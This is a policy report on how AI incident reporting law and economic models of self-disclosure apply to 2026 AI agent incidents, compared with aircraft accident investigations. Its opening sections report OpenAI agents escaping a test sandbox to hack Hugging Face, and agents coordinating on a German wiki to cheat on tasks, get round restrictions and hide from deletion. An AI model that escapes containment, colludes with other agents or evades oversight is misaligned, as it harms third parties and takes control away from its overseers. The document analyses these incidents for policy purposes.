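Chinese rules from 2023 require providers to remove unlawful AI-generated content and report it to the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The rules are mainly about controlling information rather than finding out why a system failed.

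### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state. The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" has four parts, and the attack clearly falls outside three of them.

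One part covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, and another covers loss of control of a model. Both apply only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that late amendments to the bill added the words "death or bodily injury". Without those words, the loss-of-control clause might well have covered the attack.

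A third part covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An autonomous cyberattack can qualify only on that scale.

The remaining part requires no injury. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" is exempt. KQED read this exemption as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, and the exemption is for tests designed to make a model deceive its developer.

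OpenAI still had other arguments against reporting. According to KQED, the models exploited an unknown flaw in an internal service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. Breaking through a barrier is not necessarily deception, and people could disagree about whether the episode showed a greater risk of a billion-dollar disaster. The developer makes these judgments first, so the state may never hear about a case the developer decides not to report.

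### Models that never reached the market

The AI Act does not require at least 50 victims, but it may not cover a model that exists only inside a laboratory. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is "placed on the market or put into service", according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A model is placed on the market when it is first supplied in the EU for distribution or use in the course of business. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before that point.

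OpenAI said that an internal research model it had never released was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web. Read literally, the exclusions would mean that Article 55 did not apply to that model. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, supports this reading, saying that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market.

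This reading can be disputed. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model (SpringLex, 2024). A recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. Apollo Research, a company that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally, or once people in the EU use its output. This argument is stronger for an AI assistant that staff use every day than for a model being tested.

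OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack alongside the more capable pre-release model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the whole episode was exempt. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report this attack but that companies may not have to report future ones. OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack.

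The Commission has begun to test the limits of its powers. In October 2026 the AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose model had broken into three outside organisations during testing. It did so after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarised a Euronews report. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations by early December. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission would then not need to settle whether the companies had to report the incidents, but it would still have to overcome the research exemption.

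### The German wiki

In May 2026 AI agents began posting on DseWiki, a largely dormant German website for programmers that anyone could edit. According to the software developer Simon Willison's summary of the researchers' timeline, the agents posted test links on another wiki on 11 May and reached DseWiki on 24 May. On 2 June a human moderator deleted the posts as spam. In the week from 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits.

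*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, the Reuters investigation by Seetharaman and Satter that revealed the episode, reported that agents used the site as a message board to exchange ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. On 19 June one agent warned that someone seemed to be deleting pages in alphabetical order, and gave the others a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

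Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the edits two months later, in late August, while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. They counted more than 15,000. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and according to server logs, much of the traffic came from a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. Nolan reported that visitors from addresses tied to OpenAI had looked at the site shortly before the activity stopped. The researchers took this as a sign that OpenAI staff had found the agents and shut them down.

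Reuters published the story on 4 September. Two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks but kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Four people said that some at the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. The next day it confirmed the incident and called it a case of misalignment, meaning that the agents had not followed human intentions. It also promised a framework for disclosing such events.

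On 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki. He would not say when the report had arrived. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) described the Commission as investigating, but Regnier was quoted as saying only that it was "monitoring the situation closely". The Next Web reported that the Commission had announced no enforcement step.

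The missing date would help show whether OpenAI reported on time. If its staff shut the agents down on 22 June, a 15-day period starting then would have ended on 7 July. If the company first understood what had happened in late August, a report in early September could have been within the 15 days. The server logs point to the earlier date, but they do not show how much the visitors understood.

It is also unclear whether any deadline applied. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown measurable harm. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, considered their tampering with the site a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disputed that description. If Olejnik is right, the Code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches might apply. Otherwise, the report may have been voluntary. OpenAI has not said publicly which duty it was fulfilling or whether the agents were running on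 a released model.

Euractiv wrote in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had not formally reported a security incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv noted that the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

American officials had even less information. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the United States would not cover these events. SB 53 would at least have let the wiki's moderator file a report, but only if the moderator had realised that the spam came from an AI developer's agents.

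After the Reuters story, volunteers kept finding other sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, so a company that monitors its agents poorly may have nothing to report.

### Britain's inspectors for automated vehicles

Britain has legislated for both incident reports and investigators, but only for self-driving vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors to examine incidents involving vehicles authorised to drive themselves. They are safety investigators, whose job is to identify and reduce risks. That purpose alone does not settle whether police could obtain an inspector's interview notes. A similar question went to the High Court after the Shoreham crash.

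In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. Until the inspectors start work, police and existing regulators will have to investigate any serious crash on their own. The inspectors will also cover only authorised vehicles on roads and in other public places, so they could not have investigated the German wiki or the attack on Hugging Face.

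## Economic models of disclosure under threat of punishment

A developer that knows of a failure nobody else has noticed must decide whether to report it. Economists have modelled this choice, mostly for polluters, price-fixers and dishonest brokers, by comparing the losses from reporting with the losses from staying silent.

### When reporting costs less than silence

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, considered someone who has caused harm and can either report it for a fixed penalty or stay silent and risk a larger one. In their model, that person reports when

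r ≤ p × s

Here r is the penalty after a report, p is the chance that the authority will discover the harm without one, and s is the penalty it then imposes.

Suppose a developer finds that its AI assistant has been giving customers dangerous advice about medicines. Staying silent carries a 20% risk of a $50 million penalty from the product regulator, an expected cost of $10 million. Reporting costs $8 million, so the developer reports. A company that dislikes risk might report even if doing so cost a little over $10 million, because that cost would be certain.

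Self-reporting also benefits the regulator. Suppose it oversees 100 developers, 30 of which have had a serious fault. Without reports, it examines 20 developers at random and finds about six of the faults. If all 30 report, it learns of every fault and needs to examine only 14 of the other 70 developers to keep their chance of being examined at 20%.

Kaplow and Shavell concluded that the penalty after a report should equal the average fine for staying silent, taking into account the chance of not being caught. If the fine is $50 million and the chance of discovery is 20%, that average is $10 million, so the discount for reporting is $40 million. Once the regulator has enough evidence to make discovery 80% likely, the discount should shrink to $10 million, so early reports earn the largest discounts. Kaplow and Shavell thought the discounts used in practice were often too small to persuade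 people to come forward.

The formula also applies to the AI reporting laws. Even if California were certain to detect a failure to report, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would by itself give a developer reason to report only when reporting cost less than that. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover is a much stronger threat. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, even a 5% chance of the maximum fine amounts to an expected fine of €15 million.

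### Why a company may avoid investigating itself

A company can only report what it knows. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, examined the earlier decision whether to investigate, and Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, developed the argument. They began with strict liability, under which a company pays for its employees' wrongdoing however carefully it supervised them.

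Monitoring employees then has two opposite effects on the company's costs. It saves money by discouraging some wrongdoing, but it also produces evidence of the wrongdoing that still happens, which the authorities may obtain. In Arlen and Kraakman's example, five employees break the law if nobody monitors them, and the authorities detect each offence with a probability of one in five. If F is the penalty for each offence, the company expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × F, or F. With monitoring, only three employees offend, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, so the company expects to pay 1.5F plus the cost of monitoring.

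Raising the penalty F doesn't help, because 1.5F is always greater than F. A higher fine only makes monitoring less attractive. Companies monitor when it prevents enough offences to outweigh the extra detection, but usually less than would be best for society.

Investigating an offence after it has happened is even harder to justify on these terms, because the investigation cannot prevent it. Arlen and Kraakman gave the example of the securities firm Princeton Newport. The government used the firm's own trading records, and later its documents and taped telephone calls, as evidence of suspected wrongdoing.

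The authors were mainly concerned with deliberate offences, but said that the basic argument also applies to accidents under strict liability. An AI agent has no salary or liberty to lose, so reading its transcripts would prevent harm by helping the developer find and fix faults, not by deterring the agent. Reading them would also create a dated record of what the developer knew. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI, reports evidence from cyber insurance that companies suppress forensic findings to avoid creating proof of negligence, and argues there is no reason to expect AI to be different.

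### Penalties that reward a company for looking

One remedy is to grant use immunity for whatever a company's own inquiry finds. Arlen and Kraakman doubted that companies would trust such a promise. Officials who have read a confession know that an offence took place, but they would have to ignore this and build their case from other evidence. A privilege that hides the findings completely also protects the employees responsible.

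A second approach is to reduce the penalty as detection becomes more likely. Suppose each offence in the example causes $10 million of harm. The penalty would be $50 million when the chance of detection is one in five, and $20 million when it is one in two. Each offence then costs the company $10 million on average whether or not it monitors, so it saves that full amount for every offence it prevents. But a company that has already found an offence must pay $20 million if it reports it, while staying silent may cost only about $10 million on average.

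The law could instead excuse any company that monitors, investigates and reports properly. That gives companies a good reason to look for problems. But a company that never pays for the harm it causes will do too much of the harmful activity, and its products will be too cheap.

Arlen and Kraakman preferred to combine a high penalty for every offence with a large reduction for companies that have monitored, investigated and reported. Suppose monitoring costs $5 million, the full penalty is $40 million and the reduced penalty is $20 million. A company that does not monitor has five offences, each with a 1/5 chance of detection, so it expects to pay $40 million. A company that does everything required has three offences, each with a 1/2 chance of detection, so it expects to pay $30 million in penalties plus $5 million for monitoring, or $35 million. It also has a reason to report what it finds.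 If the authorities have an 80% chance of discovering an offence the company already knows about, hiding it costs $32 million on average, compared with $20 million for reporting it.

This scheme is demanding for courts, which must decide whether the company monitored well enough. Arlen and Kraakman expected this to be hardest in industries without a standard way of monitoring, which probably include AI development for now. A company that expects to fail one of the tests may not bother with the others, so Arlen and Kraakman suggested separate reductions for monitoring and for reporting.

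### When another authority can also punish

All these schemes assume a single authority, or several that act as one. In the AI assistant example, the fault might also have exposed customers' medical records, and a privacy regulator could then fine the developer $15 million. The privacy regulator learns of the fault with probability 0.9 if the developer reports it to the product regulator, and with probability 0.2 if the developer stays silent.

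| Average cost to the developer | Product regulator | Privacy regulator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | $8 million | 0.9 × $15 million = $13.5 million | $21.5 million |
| Stay silent | 0.2 × $50 million = $10 million | 0.2 × $15 million = $3 million | $13 million |

The developer now stays silent, although the product regulator's offer is as generous as before, because one investigator's leniency fails if the others do not honour it. The privacy regulator's share of the cost after a report is $13.5 million, which is more than the total cost of silence, so even complete immunity from the product regulator would not change the developer's decision.

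The privacy regulator could solve the problem by capping fines at about $5.5 million for companies that report. Alternatively, the product regulator could keep the report confidential. The developer would report as long as confidentiality kept the privacy regulator's chance of learning about the fault below one in three.

Companies that fix prices and also pay bribes already face the risk that confessing to one agency may lead to a case by another that the amnesty does not bind. In the European Union, Brazil and Mexico, the competition authority can offer amnesty for price-fixing but has no power over corruption cases, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *How Anticorruption Enforcement Can Undermine Antitrust Amnesty Programs*. Luz and Spagnolo (2017), in *Leniency, collusion, corruption, and whistleblowing*, proposed a single office where a company could report several offences and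 receive leniency for all of them. They saw little hope of progress unless leniency also covered criminal charges against individuals.

Sharing more information between authorities can either increase or reduce reporting. *Global Cartels, Leniency Programs and International Antitrust Cooperation* (Choi and Gerlach, 2010) models two companies that fix prices in two countries, each with its own authority. When the authorities share leads and evidence but keep confessions confidential, companies report more than when the authorities share nothing. If the authorities also share confessions, companies facing a high risk of prosecution and large fines confess in both countries, where they would otherwise have confessed in only one. But when the authorities share confessions and the risk and fines are lower, companies that would have confessed in one country stay silent in both.

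American officials have acted on the same concern. Choi and Gerlach quote Scott Hammond of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, who said in 2003 that the division did not pass a leniency applicant's information to foreign authorities unless the applicant agreed. SB 53 does not give AI developers that control over their incident reports.

Price-fixers also have an incentive to confess before their partners do, because only the first company to come forward gets full immunity. An AI developer that discovers a fault on its own usually lacks this incentive, so the same leniency would probably produce fewer reports. The developer may face similar pressure when a separate company runs the system and has its own logs.

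### The argument against too much protection

Leniency also makes it cheaper to cause harm. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, people weigh the benefit of a harmful act against the penalty for reporting it (r) or the expected penalty for not reporting it (p × s), whichever is lower. Suppose the product regulator is the only authority, and a $9 million test would have caught the fault in the assistant before release. If the developer expects to pay $10 million for the fault, it runs the test. If it can report the fault afterwards and pay $8 million, it saves $1 million by skipping the test. With full immunity for reporting, it would have no financial reason to run even a cheap test.

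Choi and Gerlach cite a model by Motta and Polo in which leniency can encourage price-fixing cartels by lowering the penalties they expect. The legal scholar David Dana argued against immunity for environmental audits because companies would move money from preventing pollution to looking for it. Arlen and Kraakman replied that companies were looking too little, and that they would still invest in prevention if the average penalty matched the harm. But they conceded that this could require penalties larger than a company's assets. They cite a finding that about 36% of organisations convicted of federal crimes between 1984 and 1990 could not afford to compensate for the harm they had caused.

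*Underwriting the Agent Economy* opposes blanket immunity for AI companies that are certified as complying with a standard. A company with this immunity would have little reason to correct a danger the standard missed.

The objection has less force against confidentiality. In the example with two regulators, suppose the product regulator keeps the developer's report secret, so the privacy regulator's chance of finding out stays at 0.2. Reporting then costs the developer $8 million plus $3 million. The product regulator could raise its own charge to $10 million, bringing the total to $13 million, the same as the cost of silence. The developer would have as much reason as before to prevent the fault, and the product regulator would hear about it. In practice, regulators can only guess at these probabilities, and if they set the charge too high, the developer will stay silent.

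### What the models leave out

A report may save a company money but end the career of the manager who approved the release, and that manager may help decide whether to send it. These models mostly leave out this conflict because they treat a company as a single person trying to keep its costs down. Arlen and Kraakman acknowledged the problem and suggested separate incentives for individuals, such as rewards for employees who report wrongdoing. Arlen and Lewis Kornhauser have since developed a model for balancing corporate and individual liability, according to ProMarket.

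Compulsory publicity can make companies more careful. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents and corporate disclosures, cites research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to publish their safety records in financial filings. But when reporting is voluntary, the prospect of bad publicity gives companies a reason not to report, and even an official promise of leniency would not win back lost customers.

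An AI laboratory may also worry that disclosure will help its competitors. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can warn others about a dangerous capability but may reveal its research progress by doing so, which may lead a rival to invest sooner. In the model, more advanced laboratories have more to lose from this and withhold warnings more often. A confidential channel can greatly reduce how often a warning sets off a rival's pursuit. The model concerns warnings about capabilities, but a detailed accident report could give away similar information.

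Leaks raise the expected penalty for staying silent. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the probability of detection, p, depends on how many examinations the authority carries out, but a real company may also be exposed by former employees, journalists or outside researchers. In the example with two regulators, reporting becomes cheaper than silence once the chance that both will find out anyway exceeds about one in three. That chance may start well below this level and rise past it as more of the developer's staff learn about the fault.

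Incentives to disclose have no effect if the developer has not noticed the failure, as may happen when its agents post on a stranger's website. Kaplow and Shavell mention a company that does not know a chemical it uses is regulated as toxic. A penalty for poor monitoring might lead the developer to look for failures, but to impose it a regulator would have to learn of the failure some other way or inspect the monitoring before anything went wrong.

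## Aircraft accidents: safety investigators and prosecutors

Hearings, letters, reports and judgments from real accidents can show who had a piece of evidence, who asked for it, and whether they got it. This information is more reliable than the guesses economists have to make about how often one investigator keeps evidence from another.

These records are a poor guide to how common such conflicts are. A dispute that ends in a Senate hearing produces thousands of pages, while an investigation in which police and safety staff cooperate well leaves almost no record of their relationship. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, according to NTSB's *The Party System*, and the public hears of few disputes. There is also no way to rerun a crash investigation without the police to see whether it would have finished sooner.

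### TWA 800

On 17 July 1996 a Trans World Airlines Boeing 747 exploded off Long Island soon after leaving New York, killing all 230 people on board. It was reasonable to suspect terrorism, because bombers had attacked the World Trade Center in 1993 and Oklahoma City in 1995, and many witnesses described a streak of light in the sky. The NTSB had legal priority, but the FBI took control of the hangar where staff from both agencies laid out the wreckage.

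Much of what outsiders know about that hangar comes from a hearing in May 1999, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Administrative Oversight of the Investigation of TWA Flight 800* (2000). The inquiry was not neutral, as its chairman, Senator Charles Grassley, called the FBI's work "a model of failure" before the first witness spoke. But the witnesses described under oath what they had seen, and one of the harshest, William Tobin, had been the FBI's chief metallurgist. Tobin also told the senators that the case was an aberration after 25 years of the two agencies working together very well.

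The FBI at first banned NTSB staff from taking their own photographs. Michael Marx, who ran the NTSB's materials laboratory, had an FBI photographer take pictures of the wreckage in October 1996 but never received them. His colleague Frank Zakar gave the FBI several rolls of film to develop and got none back. Zakar thought agents might simply have mishandled the film. When he asked which parts had gone to the FBI's laboratory in Washington, agents refused to give him a list but read the items out for him to write down.

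Henry Hughes, who led the reconstruction of the cabin for the NTSB, said the FBI put the victims' wet clothing in a refrigerated truck instead of drying it. The truck ran out of diesel about two months later, and mould destroyed any evidence on the clothing. Hughes also found seat covers and some missing seats in a rubbish container, and saw an FBI agent flattening a piece of wreckage with a hammer. These mistakes would have damaged a prosecution as much as the safety investigation, so poor training probably explains them better than conflicting aims do. Hughes said that 28 of about 32 FBI evidence teams had little or no forensic training, and that the FBI eventually asked him to teach them a four-hour class.

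The dispute over the cause shows the conflict of aims more clearly. FBI chemists found traces of explosives on the wreckage three times. Tobin examined the metal around the traces and found none of the damage a bomb leaves. He suggested that the traces might have come from troops the aircraft had carried or from an exercise for sniffer dogs. By mid-September, he said, the FBI's bomb technicians and the NTSB agreed with him that the parts showed no bomb or missile damage, but the officials in charge kept pursuing both theories. One supervisor ordered 1,000 random samples cut from the aircraft. Tobin refused, partly because the wreckage was the NTSB's and cutting it up would have hampered the board's work.

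The NTSB group that studied the witness accounts also depended on the FBI. It worked from the FBI's documents, which were limited to what the agents had chosen to ask and write down. The board eventually concluded that the streak of light was burning fuel from the aircraft after the explosion.

### The report that did not reach the safety board

In January 1997 three fire investigators from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), another federal police agency, finished a report on the crash. They concluded that a mechanical failure had probably caused an explosion in the centre fuel tank. Andrew Vita, a senior ATF official, worried that other 747s might have the same flaw.

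According to *FBI* (1999), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, the head of the FBI's New York office, James Kallstrom, first refused to accept the report in March 1997. He then took it but told the ATF not to give it to the NTSB. He also asked Raymond Kelly, a longtime friend who oversaw the ATF at the Treasury, to have it delivered only to the FBI, and Kelly did so. In the FBI's files, the auditors found an unsigned covering letter from Kallstrom to the NTSB's chairman, but the NTSB had no record of receiving the report from the FBI. FBI officials thought they had sent it but accepted that it might have fallen "through the cracks".

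The officials and their critics gave different reasons for withholding information. Grassley said the FBI feared it would have to give the report to the defence if it ever charged a bomber. American prosecutors must disclose evidence that could help a defendant. Kallstrom and his successor told the auditors they were wary of sharing classified or sensitive material with the NTSB because manufacturers and airlines take part in its investigations.

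The damage to safety was smaller than the hearing suggested. Vita learned from one of the report's writers that NTSB staff had worked on the same theory and knew the findings, so the board mainly lacked an official copy. It could not cite its "bootleg" copy in public, so it could not use the report to press the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, for faster action on fuel tanks. But the board had already called for safer tanks in December 1996, and the FAA did not require airlines to reduce flammable vapour in them until 2008, so the missing report can explain very little of the delay.

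The FBI closed its criminal inquiry in November 1997 without finding a crime. In August 2000 the NTSB attributed the crash to an explosion in the centre fuel tank. Later that year Congress adopted the present rule, under which the FBI takes over only when the Attorney General gives notice. The two agencies also agreed in writing on how to work together.

The new procedure would have made the FBI's role clear from the start, but it might not have changed much else. The early evidence in 1996 would probably have justified a notification, and the law sets no deadline for returning the lead to the NTSB once suspicion of a crime fades. Tobin had proposed a more modest arrangement, in which an FBI materials scientist would work alongside the NTSB after a disaster and call in more agents only if the wreckage showed signs of a crime.

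### How the party system works

The FBI was worried about the NTSB's party system. The NTSB has about 400 employees for some 2,500 transport investigations a year, so it invites the companies whose products, staff or activities were involved to join as "parties" and supply technical experts. In aviation cases only the FAA has a right to take part, and the NTSB chooses the other parties.

Every company representative signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative* and promises not to withhold anything relevant. Lawyers and anyone representing insurers or people claiming compensation cannot take part. Company representatives must also certify that they are not taking part to prepare for a lawsuit, though the company may later use the facts in court.

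The investigator in charge assigns the experts to groups, each led by an NTSB employee. Each group examines one aspect of the accident and records what it finds in shared notes. Every member signs the notes before leaving the scene, and anyone who disagrees adds the objection to them. The group's leader then drafts a factual report, which the members check. The companies take no part in the analysis, but they may propose their own findings and recommendations, which the NTSB publishes.

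The NTSB controls what participants in its investigations may disclose. A Boeing engineer working in one of the investigation's groups needs the NTSB's permission to tell colleagues outside the investigation what the group has found. If Boeing wants to warn airlines about a fault, it must first show the NTSB a draft. Only the NTSB may speak to the press. By contrast, when METR investigated OpenAI's agents in 2026, OpenAI could strike non-public information from the investigator's text.

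The obvious weakness of this arrangement is that a manufacturer helping to find the cause of an accident may soon be a defendant. Salon (1999) described critics who thought the NTSB had too little authority to make companies disclose information that could implicate them. Defenders replied that every party has an interest to protect, so their biases balance out. That defence is stronger when an airline and a manufacturer disagree than when one of them has a document that no other party has seen.

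One such document came to light in the TWA 800 investigation. Boeing had told investigators that it had no studies proving or disproving the theory that vapour in the fuel tank had exploded. It later emerged that Boeing had studied flammable vapour in the centre tank of military 747s and had not told the board. This was a different problem from the one the FBI had worried about, which was giving too much information to a board that worked with manufacturers.

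The NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall, commissioned a review from RAND, a nonprofit research institute. In *Safety in the Skies*, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) found that the system worked well in most circumstances, but that its conflicts of interest could damage an investigation's integrity or appear to. They were also worried about the NTSB itself, which lacked training, equipment and facilities and controlled information poorly. Investigators who lack expertise are less able to notice when a company's answer is incomplete.

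The RAND team recommended strengthening the party process, modernising the NTSB's methods and broadening its statements of cause. They also suggested that outsiders, including claimants and their lawyers, should be able to ask the NTSB to reconsider a finding when a lawsuit uncovered new evidence. That would let the board benefit from a court's power to force disclosure without letting lawyers take part in the investigation.

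Criticism continued after the review. The Congressional Research Service (2006) reported that some experts still wanted the NTSB to rely more on government laboratories and universities, and that companies' lobbying over the wording of findings was also a concern.

The NTSB replies that parties have "unique knowledge" of their products that it needs for a complete factual record, and that a manufacturer taking part in the investigation can start fixing a fault before the final report. The board is defending its own method, but the argument about knowledge is hard to dismiss, because the board has to know a document exists before it can subpoena it, and an engineer in the group can tell it which documents to ask for.

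### The door panel on the Boeing 737-9

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 about six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The panel turned up in a residential neighbourhood two days later. Marks on it showed that the four bolts meant to hold it in place had been missing before the flight.

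Investigators traced the fault to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington (NTSB, *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, 2025). Workers had opened the panel on 18 September 2023 to repair rivets and closed it the next day. Boeing's rules allowed only certain technicians to do this job, and none of them was working when the panel was closed. Nobody filled in the required record of the work, so no inspector checked it. Michigan Public (2025) reported that investigators never found the bolts or learned who had closed the panel.

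Boeing was a party to the investigation and broke its rules. On 25 June 2024 Elizabeth Lund, a senior vice-president, discussed possible causes of the accident while briefing journalists on quality improvements. Two days later the NTSB (2024) told Boeing's chief executive in a letter that some of what she had disclosed was inaccurate or new to its investigators. The letter was the board's second warning to Boeing that year.

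The NTSB considered expelling Boeing but chose a narrower penalty. Boeing remained a party to the investigation and kept its duties, but lost access to the information it produced. The board said it would subpoena company witnesses for a hearing in August, where Boeing could not question other participants. If the board had expelled Boeing, it would have lost some of the company's help. The narrower penalty also had a drawback, because early access to findings is supposed to help a manufacturer correct faults. In 2018 the NTSB had removed Tesla from an investigation altogether.

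The board objected in particular to Boeing's suggestion that the board was looking for the person who had done the work. It said it was looking for the probable cause and did not blame individuals. Boeing's suggestion gave factory workers who believed it a reason to keep quiet, and a criminal inquiry was also under way.

That inquiry began with two earlier crashes of the 737 MAX. In 2021 Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement, a deal in which prosecutors file a charge and later drop it if the company meets certain conditions. The Justice Department was now examining whether Boeing had broken the agreement. According to NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024), the board planned to give the department's fraud division details of the unauthorised disclosures. It did not announce that it would also hand over interviews with factory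 workers, but workers might not have distinguished between the two. A judge dismissed the charge against Boeing in November 2025 at the prosecutors' request.

In June 2025 the NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its factory workers "adequate training, guidance and oversight". It also found that the FAA had not made Boeing correct repeated problems in how the company recorded the removal of parts. The NTSB criticised both organisations without blaming an individual.

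The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) could explain the Alaska Airlines door plug failure without knowing who had left out the bolts, but a prosecutor would have needed to know that to charge a worker. Flying's *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Failure* listed recommendations to redesign the door plug, refit aircraft already in service and track the removal of parts. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Boeing and its supplier were working on a backup that would hold the plug in place even without bolts, but did not expect approval before 2026.

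### Air France 447

An Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The French air safety bureau, the BEA, published its final report in July 2012, about a year after search teams had raised the flight recorders from the seabed. The BEA found that ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, the pilots made inappropriate control inputs, and they did not recognise that the aircraft had stalled.

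The criminal case lasted far longer. Investigating judges dropped it in 2019, but prosecutors appealed, and the two companies went on trial in 2022. The court acquitted them in April 2023. It found that they had made errors of "imprudence" but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

An appeal court reversed the acquittal on 21 May 2026 and convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). Airways reported that the judges called the accident a "foretold catastrophe" that the companies could have prevented by dealing sooner with known risks, including pitot tube icing and inadequate pilot training. Each company received the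 maximum fine of €225,000. Both said they would appeal, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026).

The judges and the safety investigators were answering different questions about the pilots, so their conclusions need not conflict. Safety investigators list a pilot's wrong input as a cause because a different input might have saved the aircraft. A court can accept this and still hold the companies responsible if they had not prepared the pilots for the emergency. The two courts, ruling 14 and 17 years after the accident, disagreed on the harder legal question of whether earlier action by the companies would have prevented the crash.

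It is difficult to tell how far the courts relied on the safety report. The report was public, and the appeal judges' reasons overlap with it on icing and training. But French investigating judges appoint their own technical experts, and here they commissioned several reports. The appeal judges could have reached the same conclusions from those reports.

### Delay, lost evidence and responsibility

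| | TWA 800 | 737-9 door panel | Air France 447 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to the safety findings | 4 years | 17 months | 3 years |
| Criminal inquiry | The FBI closed it after 16 months | Prosecutors examined whether Boeing had broken an earlier deal | Convictions after 17 years, with further appeals announced |
| Evidence lost | Clothing and film | The bolts; nobody had recorded the work | Recorders lay on the seabed for almost two years |
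| Evidence withheld | The ATF report, and Boeing's fuel tank study | Boeing disclosed information new to the investigators at a press briefing | No comparable dispute became public |
| Safety changes | Rule on flammable vapour in 2008 | Redesign of the panel, with new recommendations on training and inspection | Air France replaced its pitot tubes after the crash |
| Held responsible | Nobody, in a criminal court | Boeing and the FAA, in the safety findings | Airbus and Air France, in a criminal court |

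The TWA case is the only one in which one investigator clearly damaged or withheld evidence that another needed. Even there, the FBI could not have caused the whole delay, because the board's four-year investigation included recovering most of an aircraft from the sea. In the door panel inquiry, the most important record was missing because a worker had failed to write it months before the accident, so no rule on sharing evidence could have recovered it.

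The French case shows that a long prosecution need not hold up a safety report or a repair. razomua.media's *17 years after AF447 disaster* reported that Air France knew of the pitot tube problem but put off replacing the tubes while it waited for Airbus's advice, then replaced them across its fleet after the crash. The convictions came far too late to prompt that change. Another French prosecution was also slow. France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) reported that a Paris court convicted the Spanish airline Swiftair in September 2026 over a July 2014 crash in the Sahel that killed 116 people. Swiftair's fine was also €225,000.

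A fine of that size gives a large manufacturer little financial reason to replace a part sooner. A conviction can still damage the company's reputation, and it gives bereaved families a public finding of fault, which a safety investigator has no power to make.

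## Crashes of automated cars

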